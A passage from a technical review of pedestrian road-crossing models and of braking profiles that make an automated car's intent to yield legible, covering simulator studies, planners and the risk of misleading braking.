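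Nissan funded the thesis in which Tzigieras modelled how pedestrians interpret an approaching car. The University of Leeds announced another such model in *Making self driving cars human friendly*, which says that signalling that it is safe to cross saves both sides time and effort.

Yueyang Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 model learns to cross by trial and error, list four effects that a simulated pedestrian should reproduce:

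- People accept a gap more often when the time to arrival is longer.
- At the same time to arrival, they accept it more often in front of a faster car.
- When the car yields, the effect of speed tends to reverse, and people cross sooner if the car is slower.
- They also cross sooner if the yielding car stops farther away.

A model that misses one of these could mislead a developer, but reproducing all four is easier than it sounds. Two of the models below use the headset experiment by Giles and colleagues, in which slower cars and cars that stopped farther back also stopped sooner. A simulated pedestrian whose only rule was to wait for the car to stop would therefore reproduce the last two effects. A harder test is whether the model predicts how many people set off while the car is still braking.

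### Evidence that builds up to a crossing

Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, treat the decision as a build-up of noisy evidence:

dA/dt = −α × A + s + noise

Here A is the evidence in favour of crossing, α sets how fast old evidence fades, and s is what the pedestrian sees at that moment. The pedestrian sets off when A passes a threshold. Models of this kind usually have a second threshold for deciding not to cross (Theisen, Schießl and Einhäuser, 2024, *Pedestrians' road-crossing decisions*). Pekkanen and colleagues use only one, so their simulated pedestrian can wait but never decides against crossing.

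The input s depends on an adjusted time to arrival, G:

s = arctan(m × (G − 1.64))

G = TTA + 0.75 × (d / 50 km/h − TTA) + 0.59 × (tau-dot + 1)

The evidence grows when G is above 1.64 seconds and shrinks when it is below. The middle term of G compares the actual time to arrival with the time the car would need at 50 km/h, a typical speed that the model assumes the pedestrian expects. This term raises G for faster cars and lowers it for slower ones, which produces the speed effect. The last term is zero for a car at constant speed and positive for one that is braking.

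The two Leeds cars that brake from 40 km/h show how the terms combine. When the early-onset car is 12.4 metres away, its time to arrival is 2.84 seconds. The speed term subtracts 1.46 seconds and the braking term adds 0.37, so G is 1.75 seconds and the evidence grows. For the late-onset car at the same distance, G is about 1.5 seconds and the evidence shrinks. Gentle braking therefore has the advantage in the model at that distance, as it did with the Leeds participants.

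Pekkanen and colleagues fitted one set of values to all 20 people in the headset experiment. They left out the two trials in which the car slowed to 5 km/h, because a programming error had corrupted some of the data. The model's average crossing times were off by 0.22 seconds for constant-speed cars and 0.47 seconds for yielding ones.

The fit was clearly worse without the braking term, so people crossed more readily than the longer time to arrival alone would predict. Pekkanen and colleagues take this as evidence of a process like recognising intent or estimating acceleration. But the braking term may partly be compensating for the speed term, which lowers the predicted chance of crossing in front of any slow car, including one that is slow because it is yielding. The published fits are consistent with this, since adding the braking term improved the log-likelihood, a measure of how well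 the model predicts the data, by 16.7 with the speed term present but by only 4.4 without it.

A second study tested the model on 40 people who physically walked between two cars in the Leeds simulator. Pekkanen and colleagues kept all the fitted values except the one that sets when a car counts as having passed, and added a value for the headlight flashes that some cars gave. The average error for yielding cars without flashes was 0.44 seconds, about the same as before. This is the best evidence that the model works outside the experiment that produced it, but the model's crossing times were more spread out than the participants'.

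According to Wang and colleagues, the model reproduces every effect on the list except the reversal of the speed effect. It includes a cue to braking but no estimate of what the car will do.

### Switching from looming to tau-dot

The two-stage account of crossing, in which people first judge the gap and later look at how the car is driving, is also the basis of a model. Tian, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Interacting with Yielding Vehicles*, fitted it to 2,160 trials with 60 people, from the same simulator experiment that supplied Pekkanen and colleagues' second study. The simulation works in three steps:

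1. When the gap opens, the pedestrian decides once, from looming alone. The probability of crossing is 1 / (1 + exp(10.34 + 2.25 × ln(looming))).
2. If the pedestrian waits and tau-dot rises above −0.44, the decision reopens. At each further step the probability of crossing is 0.01 + 0.01 × tau-dot, and it becomes 1 when the car stops.
3. After either decision, the model draws a random delay before the first step into the road.

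For a car 1.95 metres wide and 4 seconds away, the first formula gives 46% at 25 mph and 64% at 35 mph, so the model reproduces the effects of time to arrival and speed. In theory, the switch should come at −0.5, where the braking becomes just strong enough to stop the car in time. Tian and colleagues tried values from −0.8 to 1 and found the smallest error at −0.44, which is close enough to support this prediction.

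Their simulated crossing times were statistically indistinguishable from the real ones in 10 of the 12 combinations of speed and gap, compared with only two for Pekkanen and colleagues' model. At 25 mph and 4 seconds, for example, that model predicted that a fair number of people would cross between about one and three seconds after the gap opened, when hardly anybody did. This is a serious fault in a model meant for evaluating braking, because only crossings in front of a moving, braking car count as evidence.

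The comparison was uneven, though. Tian and colleagues fitted their own model to the data they scored it on, but the values they list for the rival model match, after rounding, those from the headset experiment. Pekkanen and colleagues had to change one of those values for this simulator, and doing so greatly improved the fit.

The 2025 model is weak at comparing ways of braking, because Tian and colleagues fitted its second stage in steps of tau-dot rather than time. Once both are braking, the early-onset and late-onset Leeds cars have the same tau-dot at every distance, so they go through identical steps, and both pass −0.44 when they are 23.3 metres away. A simulation that uses these steps therefore predicts that the same share of people will decide to cross before each car stops, and only the random delay can make the results for the two cars differ. At Leeds, though, more people set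 off before the gently braking car had stopped than before the other car had.

The two poor fits were at 25 mph with gaps of 2 and 3 seconds, where people crossed more readily than the model predicted. Tian and colleagues suggest that people may take a low speed as a sign of yielding, which the model leaves out. The model therefore does not fully reproduce the reversal of the speed effect. The effect of stopping distance is untested because every car stopped 2.5 metres away. In the model, passing −0.44 represents a judgement that the car is currently braking enough, not a belief about its intent.

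### Learning to cross by trial and error

The 2024 model by Wang and colleagues has no formula for the decision. A simulated pedestrian practises crossing tens of thousands of times and learns whatever earns the most reward. A collision costs 20 points, and a safe crossing earns

20 − 0.01 × t − c / TTA

where t is the time taken and c is the strength of the aversion to looming. The simulated pedestrian judges how far away the car is from its angle below the horizon, with some random error. For small errors, the resulting error in distance is roughly the angular error times the distance squared, divided by an eye height of 1.6 metres. A car twice as far away is therefore about four times as hard to place. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy readings, turns successive glimpses into estimates of position and speed.

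Training the model with and without each assumption shows which effects depend on it. The last column gives the average error in crossing time.

| Version | Time to arrival | Speed effect | Reversal when yielding | Stopping distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect vision, no aversion | no | no | no | no | 2.90 s |
| Aversion only | yes | no | partly | yes | 0.94 s |
| Noisy vision only | yes | yes | partly | no | 1.30 s |
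| Both | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.34 s |

With perfect vision and no aversion to looming, the simulated pedestrian took every safe gap immediately. Wang and colleagues define looming as 1 / time to arrival (TTA) rather than as the growth rate of the image, so it is the same for a fast and a slow car with equal TTAs. Aversion to looming therefore produced no speed effect on its own, so the effect in the full model must depend on the noisy vision. Wang and colleagues say they cannot fully explain how, but their best guess is that TTA estimates are more scattered for slower cars, which makes caution worthwhile.

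They chose a separate noise level and aversion for each of the 20 people in the headset experiment. Using the same pair of values for everyone worked almost as well, with an error of 0.36 seconds. Pekkanen and colleagues' model had an error of 0.37 seconds on the same data. The two models work very differently but predict average crossing times about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence of how people decide.

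In 2026, Ruofeng Wang and colleagues used the same approach in CARLA, a driving simulator for developing and testing automated vehicles. Their simulated pedestrian sees at most the two nearest cars in each lane, up to 70 metres away, and estimates their position, speed and acceleration. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and its body responds after an average delay of 0.35 seconds. It can therefore start to cross and then retreat, which the other models do not allow.

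All four effects appeared in the right direction, as did six other kinds of behaviour, such as hesitating more in dense traffic. Wang and colleagues checked whether the model's curves showed the same pattern as the headset data, but they did not fit the model to human crossing times. So the model can suggest which of two braking profiles gets people across sooner, but not by how much.

During training, cars never gave way to the simulated pedestrian. They slowed only for traffic lights, queues and one another, so the pedestrian could not learn that a braking car might be braking for it. It still crossed sooner in front of cars that approached more slowly or stopped farther away. This supports the view that a response to visible danger can produce both effects, and Wang and colleagues list among the model's limitations that it does not infer intent.

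The simulated pedestrian was hit in 7.5% of 10,000 attempted crossings, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's standard pedestrian. Both rates are far higher than on any real street. The rewards may be part of the reason. The pedestrian gains 45 points in all for reaching the other side, loses 120 for a collision, and loses 2 for ten seconds of delay. Under this scoring, saving ten seconds is worth an extra 1.2% chance of being hit. A developer therefore can't assume that a collision in such a simulation happened because the car's braking misled the pedestrian.

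### Modelling the belief itself

Tzigieras set out to model the belief that a car is stopping. His starting point was an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2009), in which people watched a figure move through a maze and judged which of several goals it was heading for. Baker and colleagues explained the judgements with Bayes' rule, which for a car becomes

P(stopping | motion seen) ∝ P(motion seen | stopping) × P(stopping)

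The belief that a car is stopping depends on how well the car's motion fits that of a stopping car and on how likely stopping seemed beforehand. Tzigieras compared three ways of estimating it.

**Observed braking.** The observation-based model updates the belief only from signs of deceleration. One version uses the deceleration itself, and the other uses tau-dot, which a person could more plausibly see. Because the readings are noisy, each kind of behaviour produces a bell-shaped spread of values.

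Suppose, with invented numbers, that readings of tau-dot centre on −1 for a passing car and −0.45 for a stopping one, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. Someone who starts with a 50% belief that the car is stopping should lower it to 28% after a reading of −1, to 13% after a second such reading, and to 6% after a third.

This calculation gives the same answer at every speed, because tau-dot is −1 for any car that holds its speed. But the Leeds participants mistook slow constant-speed cars for stopping ones much more often than they mistook fast ones. Tzigieras found that the model's estimates correlated fairly well with average beliefs overall but were poor for constant-speed cars. Errors on these cars are the most serious for the gap acceptance test, because it uses them as the baseline for comparison. The overall correlation can hide the problem because two thirds of the clips showed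 yielding cars.

In the value-based model, pedestrians expect the driver or the automated vehicle to do whatever serves it best. Their belief that a car will stop can therefore depend on its speed, even when it isn't braking. A slow car loses little by stopping, while a fast one has to regain more speed afterwards, so a pedestrian who reasons this way would find it more plausible that the slow car will stop.

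The value-based model captured most of the effects of the car's motion, but was less successful when the car was about to stop. By then, a pedestrian no longer needs to work out what it would be sensible for the car to do, because they can see it stopping.

The combined model adds the two kinds of evidence. Tzigieras proposes that people rely on expectations while the car is far away and on observed braking as it gets close. This model reproduced all the patterns in the average beliefs, with a near-perfect correlation and the smallest error of the three models.

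Tzigieras first tested all three models on the Leeds judgements. A model with two sources of evidence has more freedom to fit the data it was built on, so he ran a second experiment that repeated some of the original approaches and added new speeds and manoeuvres, including the car that slows early and then rolls on. The repeated approaches replicated the earlier findings. The combined model again had a near-perfect correlation and the smallest error, and it also predicted beliefs about the new approaches.

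Tzigieras tested the models on the new data with their old parameter values, then after refitting one parameter, and finally after refitting all of them. A developer with a new braking profile will have no human judgements of it to refit the models to, so performance with the old values matters most to them.

The results are good evidence that people combine what they see with what they expect, but weaker evidence that they work out what is best for the driver, since a simple habit of expecting slow cars to stop might produce much the same beliefs. The value-based part also assumes that pedestrians reason about a driverless car as they would about a driver. That may change as people get used to cars that give way more reliably than drivers do.

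For screening, a developer can run the combined model on a yielding approach and the matched constant-speed approach to see how early pedestrians' predicted beliefs about whether the car is stopping diverge, which the crossing models can't show. The combined model should also flag a car that people would wrongly think is stopping, such as one driving slowly at a steady 25 km/h. However, it does not predict who will cross, and at Leeds people often crossed in front of fast cars they did not expect to stop.

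### When a model is enough

The table sets out what each model offers.

| Model | Human data | Effects on crossing | Estimate of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pekkanen and colleagues | 20 people in a headset, then 40 walking | all but the reversal | braking cue only |
| Tian and colleagues, 2025 | 60 people walking | time to arrival and speed; stopping distance untested | switch when braking is strong enough |
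| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 20 people in a headset | all four | none |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | none fitted | all four, in direction only | none |
| Tzigieras | judgements from two experiments | does not predict crossing | yes |

A model is good enough to discard poor braking profiles if the speeds, gaps and stopping distances resemble those in its data and the predicted differences are large. Pekkanen and colleagues' error of nearly half a second for yielding cars is a rough guide to how large. If the model predicts that people will cross 0.2 seconds sooner with one profile than another, the developer should treat the two as equal, but a difference of two seconds is worth acting on. A sensible first check is to run the model on the early-onset and late-onset Leeds approaches, since none of the four crossing models was fitted to those crossings. A model that predicts no difference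 between the two approaches should not be used to choose between gentle and hard braking.

Searching for the best profile is riskier than discarding bad ones, because the search tends to select profiles that the model gets wrong. In the 2025 model, a steadily braking car passes −0.44 when its distance is 9.3 times its stopping margin. A search would therefore favour cars that stop very far back, though the model's data contain only one margin. A real pedestrian who saw a car stop 20 metres away might think it had stopped for something else. The same risk arises when the car's own planner uses a crossing model, because the planner searches for a good way to brake in every encounter.

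Trials with people are still needed to test any motion the models leave out, such as a sideways shift or a dip of the car's nose, and to cover pedestrians unlike the mostly young adults who supplied the data. Braking profiles that pass the screening also need testing with people, alongside matched constant-speed trials, before a car uses them near anyone. Only people can show whether pedestrians understand a way of braking, because a simulated pedestrian steps out early as a result of its designers' assumptions, and does so even in models that don't represent intent.

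## Planning braking so that it is understood

A developer who screens braking profiles on a computer picks a few in advance. The car's planner, the software that sets its speed from moment to moment, could instead work out in each encounter how to brake so that the person at the kerb understands the car's intent. The theory for this comes mostly from research on robot arms.

### Legible and predictable motion

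Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, imagine a robot and a person clearing a table together. Two objects stand close together, and the robot reaches for the one on the right. If its hand goes straight there, the motion is predictable, because it matches what an observer who already knew the goal would expect. Early in the reach, though, the hand is also heading roughly towards the object on the left. If it first swings out to the right, the motion is less predictable but more legible, because an observer can infer the correct goal quickly and confidently.

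The calculation assumes that people expect efficient movement. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and an observer considers costlier paths exponentially less likely, so one extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less probable. Bayes' rule then gives the observer's belief about each goal:

P(goal | motion so far) ∝ exp(V(start) − V(now)) × P(goal)

Here V is the lowest cost of reaching that goal from a given point, and P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The cost of the path already travelled is the same for every goal, so it cancels out.

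Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost of reaching either object from the start is 4 units. After the first part of the movement, the remaining cost is 2 units for the right-hand object and 3 for the left-hand one. The odds in favour of the right-hand object are then exp(2) to exp(1), so an observer who initially thought the two equally likely should be 73% sure that the hand is going right.

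The legibility of a whole movement is the average belief in the correct goal, with more weight on the early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(correct goal | motion up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A simple choice for the weight f(t) is the time remaining until the movement ends.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and scored higher the earlier they answered correctly. Scores averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

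Other participants rated how well each movement matched their expectations. The direct path matched better for the dot and the human arm, as the theory predicts, but not for HERB. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, they got five different answers. Applying the theory to driverless cars therefore requires caution, because the calculation depends on what people consider efficient for the particular machine they are watching.

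### How much exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* then has a computer search for the most legible path. The search starts from the predictable path and gradually changes it to raise the legibility score. With two goals, the score can keep rising as the path bends further from the wrong goal, so the search may never settle on a sensible movement.

Real observers do not follow the formula that far and may conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the search to paths whose cost stays below a ceiling, β. They call the permitted range a trust region because the model of the observer is trustworthy only inside it.

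An online study compared seven paths to find the point at which more exaggeration stops helping. In the 297 responses analysed, legibility rose with exaggeration up to β = 40. Beyond that it stopped improving but did not clearly fall, even at β = 320. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a movement and then named the goal. They were less confident at β = 320 than at β = 40, and believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither object.

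The value of 40 applies only to that dot and scene. The useful finding is that exaggeration has a limit, which researchers can determine only by testing people.

### A car with two goals

For the pedestrian, an approaching car has two possible goals, to yield or to pass. It follows the same path in either case, so the pedestrian has to infer the goal from the timing of the car's movement.

The original theory assumes that the observer sees the motion perfectly and is unsure only of the goal. An observer can see at a glance that a hand has moved to the right, but a pedestrian has to watch a car for a while to tell that it is slowing down, and so is unsure of the motion as well as the goal. A planner that does not account for this could choose a braking profile that is legible according to the theory but looks like constant speed from the kerb.

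Whether legible braking is also predictable depends on what people expect the car to minimize. If they expect a smooth ride, this might be the square of the deceleration, added up over time. When braking from 40 km/h, this total is about 11 for the early-onset Leeds car and about 26 for the late-onset one, so the early, gentle braking is more predictable. If they expect the car to save time, the late-onset car looks more efficient because it stops sooner.

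Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) explain in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that the most predictable motion is also the most legible if it would be unlikely under any other intent. Early braking on an empty road nearly meets this condition, since a car that is going to pass has little reason to slow down. Near a junction, a speed bump or a parking space, there are other reasons to brake, so the pedestrian can infer less from the same motion.

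A yielding car can exaggerate its intent by braking earlier or harder than necessary, or by stopping further back. If it exaggerates too much, people may think it is parking or has a fault, just as they may think a robot that exaggerates its reach too much is going for neither object. To exaggerate its intent to pass, the car would have to speed up towards a pedestrian, which is dangerous if the pedestrian steps out anyway. Pedestrians may also miss the signal, since Ackermann's participants were poor at detecting acceleration.

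The legibility score also needs adjusting for cars, because it averages the observer's belief over the whole movement. A very slow approach can score well simply because it continues long after the observer is convinced. A pedestrian benefits only from becoming sure in time to act, so a better measure is how long the pedestrian takes to reach a chosen level of belief.

### A worked example

The following example compares the two Leeds cars by that measure. All the assumptions about the observer are invented:

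- The pedestrian begins with even odds that the car will yield.
- They compare two possibilities, that the car is braking at 0.96 m/s² and that it is holding its speed.
- They glance at the car every half second, and each glance gives a reading of its deceleration with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 m/s².

A reading r changes the logarithm of the odds by

0.96 × r − 0.96² / 2

For the early-onset car, the average reading is 0.96, so each glance adds an average of 0.46 to the log odds. A belief of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, or log odds of 2.2. The pedestrian therefore needs about 4.8 glances, which take about 2.4 seconds.

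The late-onset car holds its speed for 3.4 seconds. While it does, the pedestrian's average reading of its deceleration is zero, each glance subtracts 0.46 from the log-odds that the car is yielding, and the pedestrian's belief that it is yielding falls to about 4%. The car then brakes at 2.34 m/s², and each glance adds 1.79 to the log-odds. The belief takes about three more glances to reach 90%, so the pedestrian is convinced after about 4.9 seconds. These times are calculated as if the evidence arrived evenly, but the exact moment depends on when the pedestrian glances.

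When the pedestrian becomes convinced, the early-onset car is still 43 metres away and the late-onset car only 15. The late-onset car would stop more than three seconds sooner, but that may be no advantage. If the person steps out on reaching 90% and takes 3 seconds to cross, and each car then accelerates at 1 m/s², the early-onset car never has to stop and passes the crossing point after about 8.2 seconds, at 31 km/h. The late-onset car has almost stopped by the time the lane is clear and passes after about 9.6 seconds, at 8 km/h.

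The advantage of early braking depends heavily on how well people can see it.

| Error in each glance | Early onset: time to 90% | Late onset: time to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 2.4 s | 4.9 s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 5.4 s | 5.7 s |
| 2 m/s² | 9.5 s | 6.7 s |

If the error is above about 1.55 m/s², the late, hard braking convinces people first. This may be why the evidence on gentle braking seems inconsistent. People often missed gentle braking from 40 km/h on a screen but reliably noticed it at lower speeds beside a test track. A planner tuned to one setting could choose the wrong way to brake in the other.

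The example also puts the late-onset car at a disadvantage, because it assumes an observer who never considers that a car might brake later. Someone used to late-braking drivers would not take 3.4 seconds of constant speed as evidence against yielding. If their belief that the car would yield stayed at 50% until braking began, and they then compared braking at 2.34 m/s² with constant speed, they would reach 90% at about 3.8 seconds. That is still later than with early braking, but the difference is much smaller than in the example.

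The pedestrian's initial belief also matters. Leeds participants tended to assume that a slow car was stopping. If a pedestrian is initially 90% sure that a car will stop, but it is going to pass, the same calculation shows that it must hold a constant speed for 4.8 seconds before that belief falls to 10%. A car that was 6 seconds away at the start is then 1.2 seconds away. For slow cars, showing that the car will pass may therefore be more urgent than showing that it will stop.

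### Planning for the pedestrian's response

*Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, from Honda's European research institute and the University of Alcalá, describes a planner that predicts whether the pedestrian will cross. The planner does not calculate a belief about the car's intent.

It generates many candidate trajectories by choosing a point on the road and a time at which to reach it, in steps of 1 metre and 0.2 seconds, and finding the smoothest way to get there. It then plans the rest of the drive to the crossing. For each candidate, it assumes that the pedestrian makes a fresh decision every second, with this probability of crossing:

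P(cross now) = 0.37 / (1 + exp(−1.7 × (tau-dot − 0.5))) + 0.63 / (1 + exp(−1.2 × (TTA − 5)))

The first term adds a response to braking through tau-dot, and the second is the worked baseline curve, scaled down. For a car 4 seconds away, the formula gives 17% if the car holds its speed, 20% if it brakes just enough to stop at the pedestrian, and 26% if it brakes so hard that the time to arrival stops falling.

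The planner scores each candidate on the comfort and progress of the car, the pedestrian's expected progress and the pedestrian's expected waiting time. In simulations with a car travelling at 36 km/h, the result depended on the starting distance:

- At 30 metres, the car drove on. Braking would have cost comfort and time without making the pedestrian much more likely to cross.
- At 40 metres, it yielded, and for a while braked hard enough for the time to arrival to grow.
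- At 90 metres, it drove on and sped up slightly, because the planner expected the pedestrian to cross almost at once.

The choices at 30 and 40 metres are sensible if the predictions are right, but the formula has weaknesses. For a car that starts 3 seconds away and never slows down, it implies that about 15% of people will have decided to cross by the time the car is a second away. At Leeds, hardly anyone crossed in front of such a car. The discrepancy is partly because the formula ignores earlier refusals, so a simulated pedestrian who refuses one gap may accept a worse one a second later. Real people who have just refused a gap tend to be the cautious ones. The planner's developers describe their results as preliminary and intend to test it with people.

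Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making*, have already put people in front of their planner. It uses model predictive control, which means that the software plans the next few seconds, carries out the first step and then plans again. Inside the plan is a simple pedestrian, whose walking speed follows a gap-acceptance curve:

walking speed = normal speed / (1 + exp(c − time margin))

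The time margin is how much later the car would reach the crossing point than the pedestrian, and c sets how cautious the pedestrian is. The planner balances comfort, the car's preferred speed and safety, and must keep the car at least a minimum distance from the pedestrian. It also accounts for how strongly the pedestrian wants to cross, but gradually discounts that wish if the pedestrian stands still, so that the two do not wait for each other indefinitely.

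Varga and colleagues tested the planner with 25 people in a room with a projected street. The participants could walk, and they used a joystick to show that they wanted to cross. The researchers compared the planner with a set of rules that also used the joystick signal, and with a cautious controller that ignored it and stopped for anyone near the road. They analysed two scenarios, in which people hesitated at the kerb and then either crossed or let the car go.

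| | Cautious controller | Rules | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average duration, pedestrian crosses | 28.5 s | 18.9 s | 27.5 s |
| Average duration, car goes first | 29.7 s | 16.1 s | 17.2 s |
| People who preferred it (of 24) | 5 | 14 | 5 |

Encounters were generally shorter with the two controllers that used the joystick signal, but when the pedestrian crossed, the planner shortened them by only about a second on average. A few of those encounters were very long, mainly because the car kept adjusting its speed when someone hesitated halfway across. Among the objective measures, the only statistically significant difference between the planner and the rules was in average time to arrival when the car went first, and it was just a third of a second.

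Both of these controllers also left tighter safety margins, with an average time to arrival of about 8 seconds, compared with more than 40 for the cautious controller. That comparison exaggerates the extra danger, because time to arrival becomes very large when a car is almost stationary, and the cautious car spent much of its time waiting.

The experiment shows that a gap-acceptance curve can run inside a real-time planner, but not that people understood the braking. The researchers had told participants roughly whether to cross or wait, and the car received their wishes through a joystick. Some participants said they were unsure whether the car had noticed them. The simulated pedestrian also responds only to the time margin, so nothing in the planner favours braking that people recognise as yielding.

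### Brief braking by a car that does not yield

Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024) tested more directly how braking affects drivers' decisions. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, they asked whether a driverless car with the right of way could influence a driver waiting to turn left across its path. Nineteen people made 3,800 such turns in a driving simulator. The oncoming car appeared 80 metres away, with a time to arrival of 4.5 or 5.5 seconds.

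In some trials the car performed a "deceleration nudge". It braked at 4 m/s² for one second, then accelerated at the same rate for another second to regain its original speed. The car never gave way, but the nudge multiplied the odds that the driver would turn in front of it by about 1.6. In the fitted model, a typical driver's probability of turning at the shorter gap rose from about 25% to 35%. The reverse manoeuvre, a brief acceleration, had no detectable effect on whether drivers turned.

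These drivers responded to braking that did not mean the car was yielding, but it is less clear that the braking misled them. When the shorter-gap car was at its slowest, its time to arrival was 4.3 seconds, compared with 3.25 for a car that had held its speed. A second later, the difference had shrunk to 0.2 seconds. In the fitted model, the brief slowdown affected decisions as much as adding about 0.27 seconds to the initial time to arrival, which is close to the 0.22 to 0.28 seconds by which it delayed the car. On average, drivers accepted the gap more often, by roughly as much as the extra time justified.

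The researchers' models of the decision support the same conclusion. Adding a separate response to the car's acceleration did not improve them, so distance and time to arrival were enough to explain what drivers did. Zgonnikov and colleagues suggest that the simulator's limited picture quality or the long distances may have made the acceleration hard to see. But on this evidence, drivers turned because the gap looked better, not because they thought the car was letting them go.

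Participants could press a button if the car's behaviour seemed confusing, and they did so slightly more often after a deceleration nudge than when the car kept a constant speed. Zgonnikov and colleagues do not recommend using the nudges. They call them ambiguous by design, because the car briefly signals that it will yield and then that it won't.

The effect may not carry over to other manoeuvres. *In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) tested 30 drivers, who decided whether to overtake a slow vehicle while another car approached from 240 or 280 metres away. In some trials, the oncoming car braked at 2.5 or 5 m/s² for two seconds and then recovered its speed. Neither level of braking had a detectable effect, and it made no difference whether the drivers believed that the oncoming car was automated. A change in speed is probably very hard to see at those distances. The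 drivers were also far less sensitive to the initial time gap. An extra second multiplied the odds of overtaking by only about 1.3, whereas it multiplied the odds of turning by about 6 in the left-turn study.

### Which intent to signal

A planner can make the wrong part of a vehicle's intent legible. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, 45 people repeatedly walked past a robot in a corridor 2 metres wide. One controller made the robot's destination clear from its motion, three signalled the side on which it would pass, and the fifth was not designed to signal.

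Goyal and colleagues measured how long before the closest approach it was clear that the robot and the person would pass at least 0.8 metres apart. The average was between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds when the robot signalled its passing side, 0.3 seconds when it didn't signal, and 0.1 seconds when it signalled its destination. People needed to know which side the robot would pass on, and its destination was already obvious because it could only be going to the other end of the corridor.

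A pedestrian at a crossing similarly needs to know who will go first. Clear braking helps only if people can tell that the car is slowing for them. A car braking for a junction just beyond the crossing could make its intent at the junction clear and still mislead someone at the kerb into thinking it will let them cross.

The hallway result is weaker evidence that people understood the robot than it appears, because the measure depends on how both the person and the robot move. A robot that moves aside early makes a collision unlikely even if the person walks straight on, and the robots that signalled a passing side did more of the avoiding. A braking car creates the same problem because it enlarges the gap whether or not anyone understands why it is braking.

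Participants reported no difference between the controllers in how easily they could tell where the robot was going, but that question was about its destination, not the side on which it would pass. In a second experiment, another 45 people listened to a recording and answered questions about it while walking. Signalling the passing side still helped the robot and the participant avoid each other earlier, but the distracted participants no longer rated the signalling robots as more competent. People may therefore benefit from the information in a robot's motion without being aware of it.

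Motion can also convey too little. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. They answered correctly about 14% of the time when the robot gave no signal, 44% when it leaned, gestured or crouched, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. Body movement made people more accurate but did not increase their confidence or trust.

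These figures overstate how poorly motion would communicate a car's intent. The spoken and written messages stated the robot's next action, and the researchers had enlarged the display in the videos, but they had not designed the movements to be as legible as possible. The postures were also added to the robot's route, and people had to guess what a conventional gesture such as a bow meant. Braking is part of how a car yields, and a car that has lost half its speed is easier to cross in front of.

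### Persuading without informing

That practical advantage is also a reason to distrust planners that aim for more crossings. Motion can get people to cross by giving them a larger gap, by making them think that the car is yielding, or both. Honda's planner receives the same reward for a predicted crossing in each case. A planner would also be rewarded for the deceleration nudge if its pedestrian model predicted more crossings after brief slowing.

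In a single encounter with a car that reliably yields, what the pedestrian believes about the car's intent makes little difference, as long as they cross safely and nobody wastes time. It matters more when the car may change its plan after the pedestrian has stepped out, or when people apply what they have learned to other cars.

Bayes' rule shows that if some cars brake as if to yield and then pass, braking can become weaker evidence of yielding for all cars. In the worked example, an observer who sees gentle braking is 90% sure after 2.4 seconds that the car is yielding. If one in three passing cars began with the same gentle braking before speeding up again, an observer who knew this should be only 71% sure after 2.4 seconds. However long the initial braking lasted, the belief could not rise above 75% until the yielding and passing cars began to move differently. Dragan and Srinivasa note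 that their method could also produce deliberately ambiguous or deceptive motion.

A planner that maximises the observer's belief in the correct goal is partly protected against making every car seem to be yielding, provided that its developers score it on passing as well as yielding. Such motion would then gain points when the car yields and lose them when it passes. A planner scored only on crossings in front of yielding cars lacks this protection.

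We can run the same check on people by adding matched trials in which the car does not yield. Suppose two planners each face 100 pedestrians, with starting gaps too short to cross safely unless the car slows down. With the first planner, 60 people step out before the yielding car has stopped, and 5 step out when the car is going to pass. With the second, the numbers are 75 and 30. More people cross with the second planner, but it has mostly made them bolder. The difference between yielding and passing trials is 55 people for the first planner and 45 for the second, so pedestrians are better at telling whether the car will yield with the first.

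The non-yielding trials should include the planner's own motion when the car goes first, as well as the usual car at constant speed. If the planner approaches every crossing slowly, for example, people may step out more often whether or not the car is going to yield. Trials that used only a car holding its normal speed would not reveal that.

A third kind of trial can show the effect of the first few seconds of braking. The car starts like the early-onset Leeds car but releases the brake after 5.4 seconds, when it is about 21 metres away and travelling at 21 km/h. If it then accelerates at 1 m/s², it arrives in 2.8 seconds, slightly less than the 3 seconds a pedestrian needs to cross the lane. Until the car releases the brake, its approach is identical to the yielding one, so about the same number of people should step out. A car that stopped yielding in this way would endanger those who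 step out in the last moments before the release.

After the car releases its brakes, people who read its intent should stop stepping out, while those responding only to its low speed may continue. The researcher should first check that people can see the car speeding up. The trial should be run in a simulator, where a pedestrian who misreads the car cannot be hurt.

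## Checking the findings on real streets, and where motion is misread

People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, so they may take chances they would avoid on a street. Simulated streets also tend to be empty, so a braking car can only be braking for the participant, whereas on a real street it may be slowing for something or somebody else.

### Real cars on quiet roads

Field experiments use a real car but usually leave out the rest of the street. *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (Rodríguez Palmeiro, Van der Kint and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want a different gap when a car looks driverless. On a closed road in Delft, 24 students each faced a white Toyota Prius 20 times. In most trials a passenger drove it with a joystick while the person in the driver's seat read a newspaper, ignored the pedestrian or pretended to drive. In some trials the car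 had a "self-driving" sign. The car always slowed from 25 km/h to between 10 and 15 km/h, and then either stopped or drove on.

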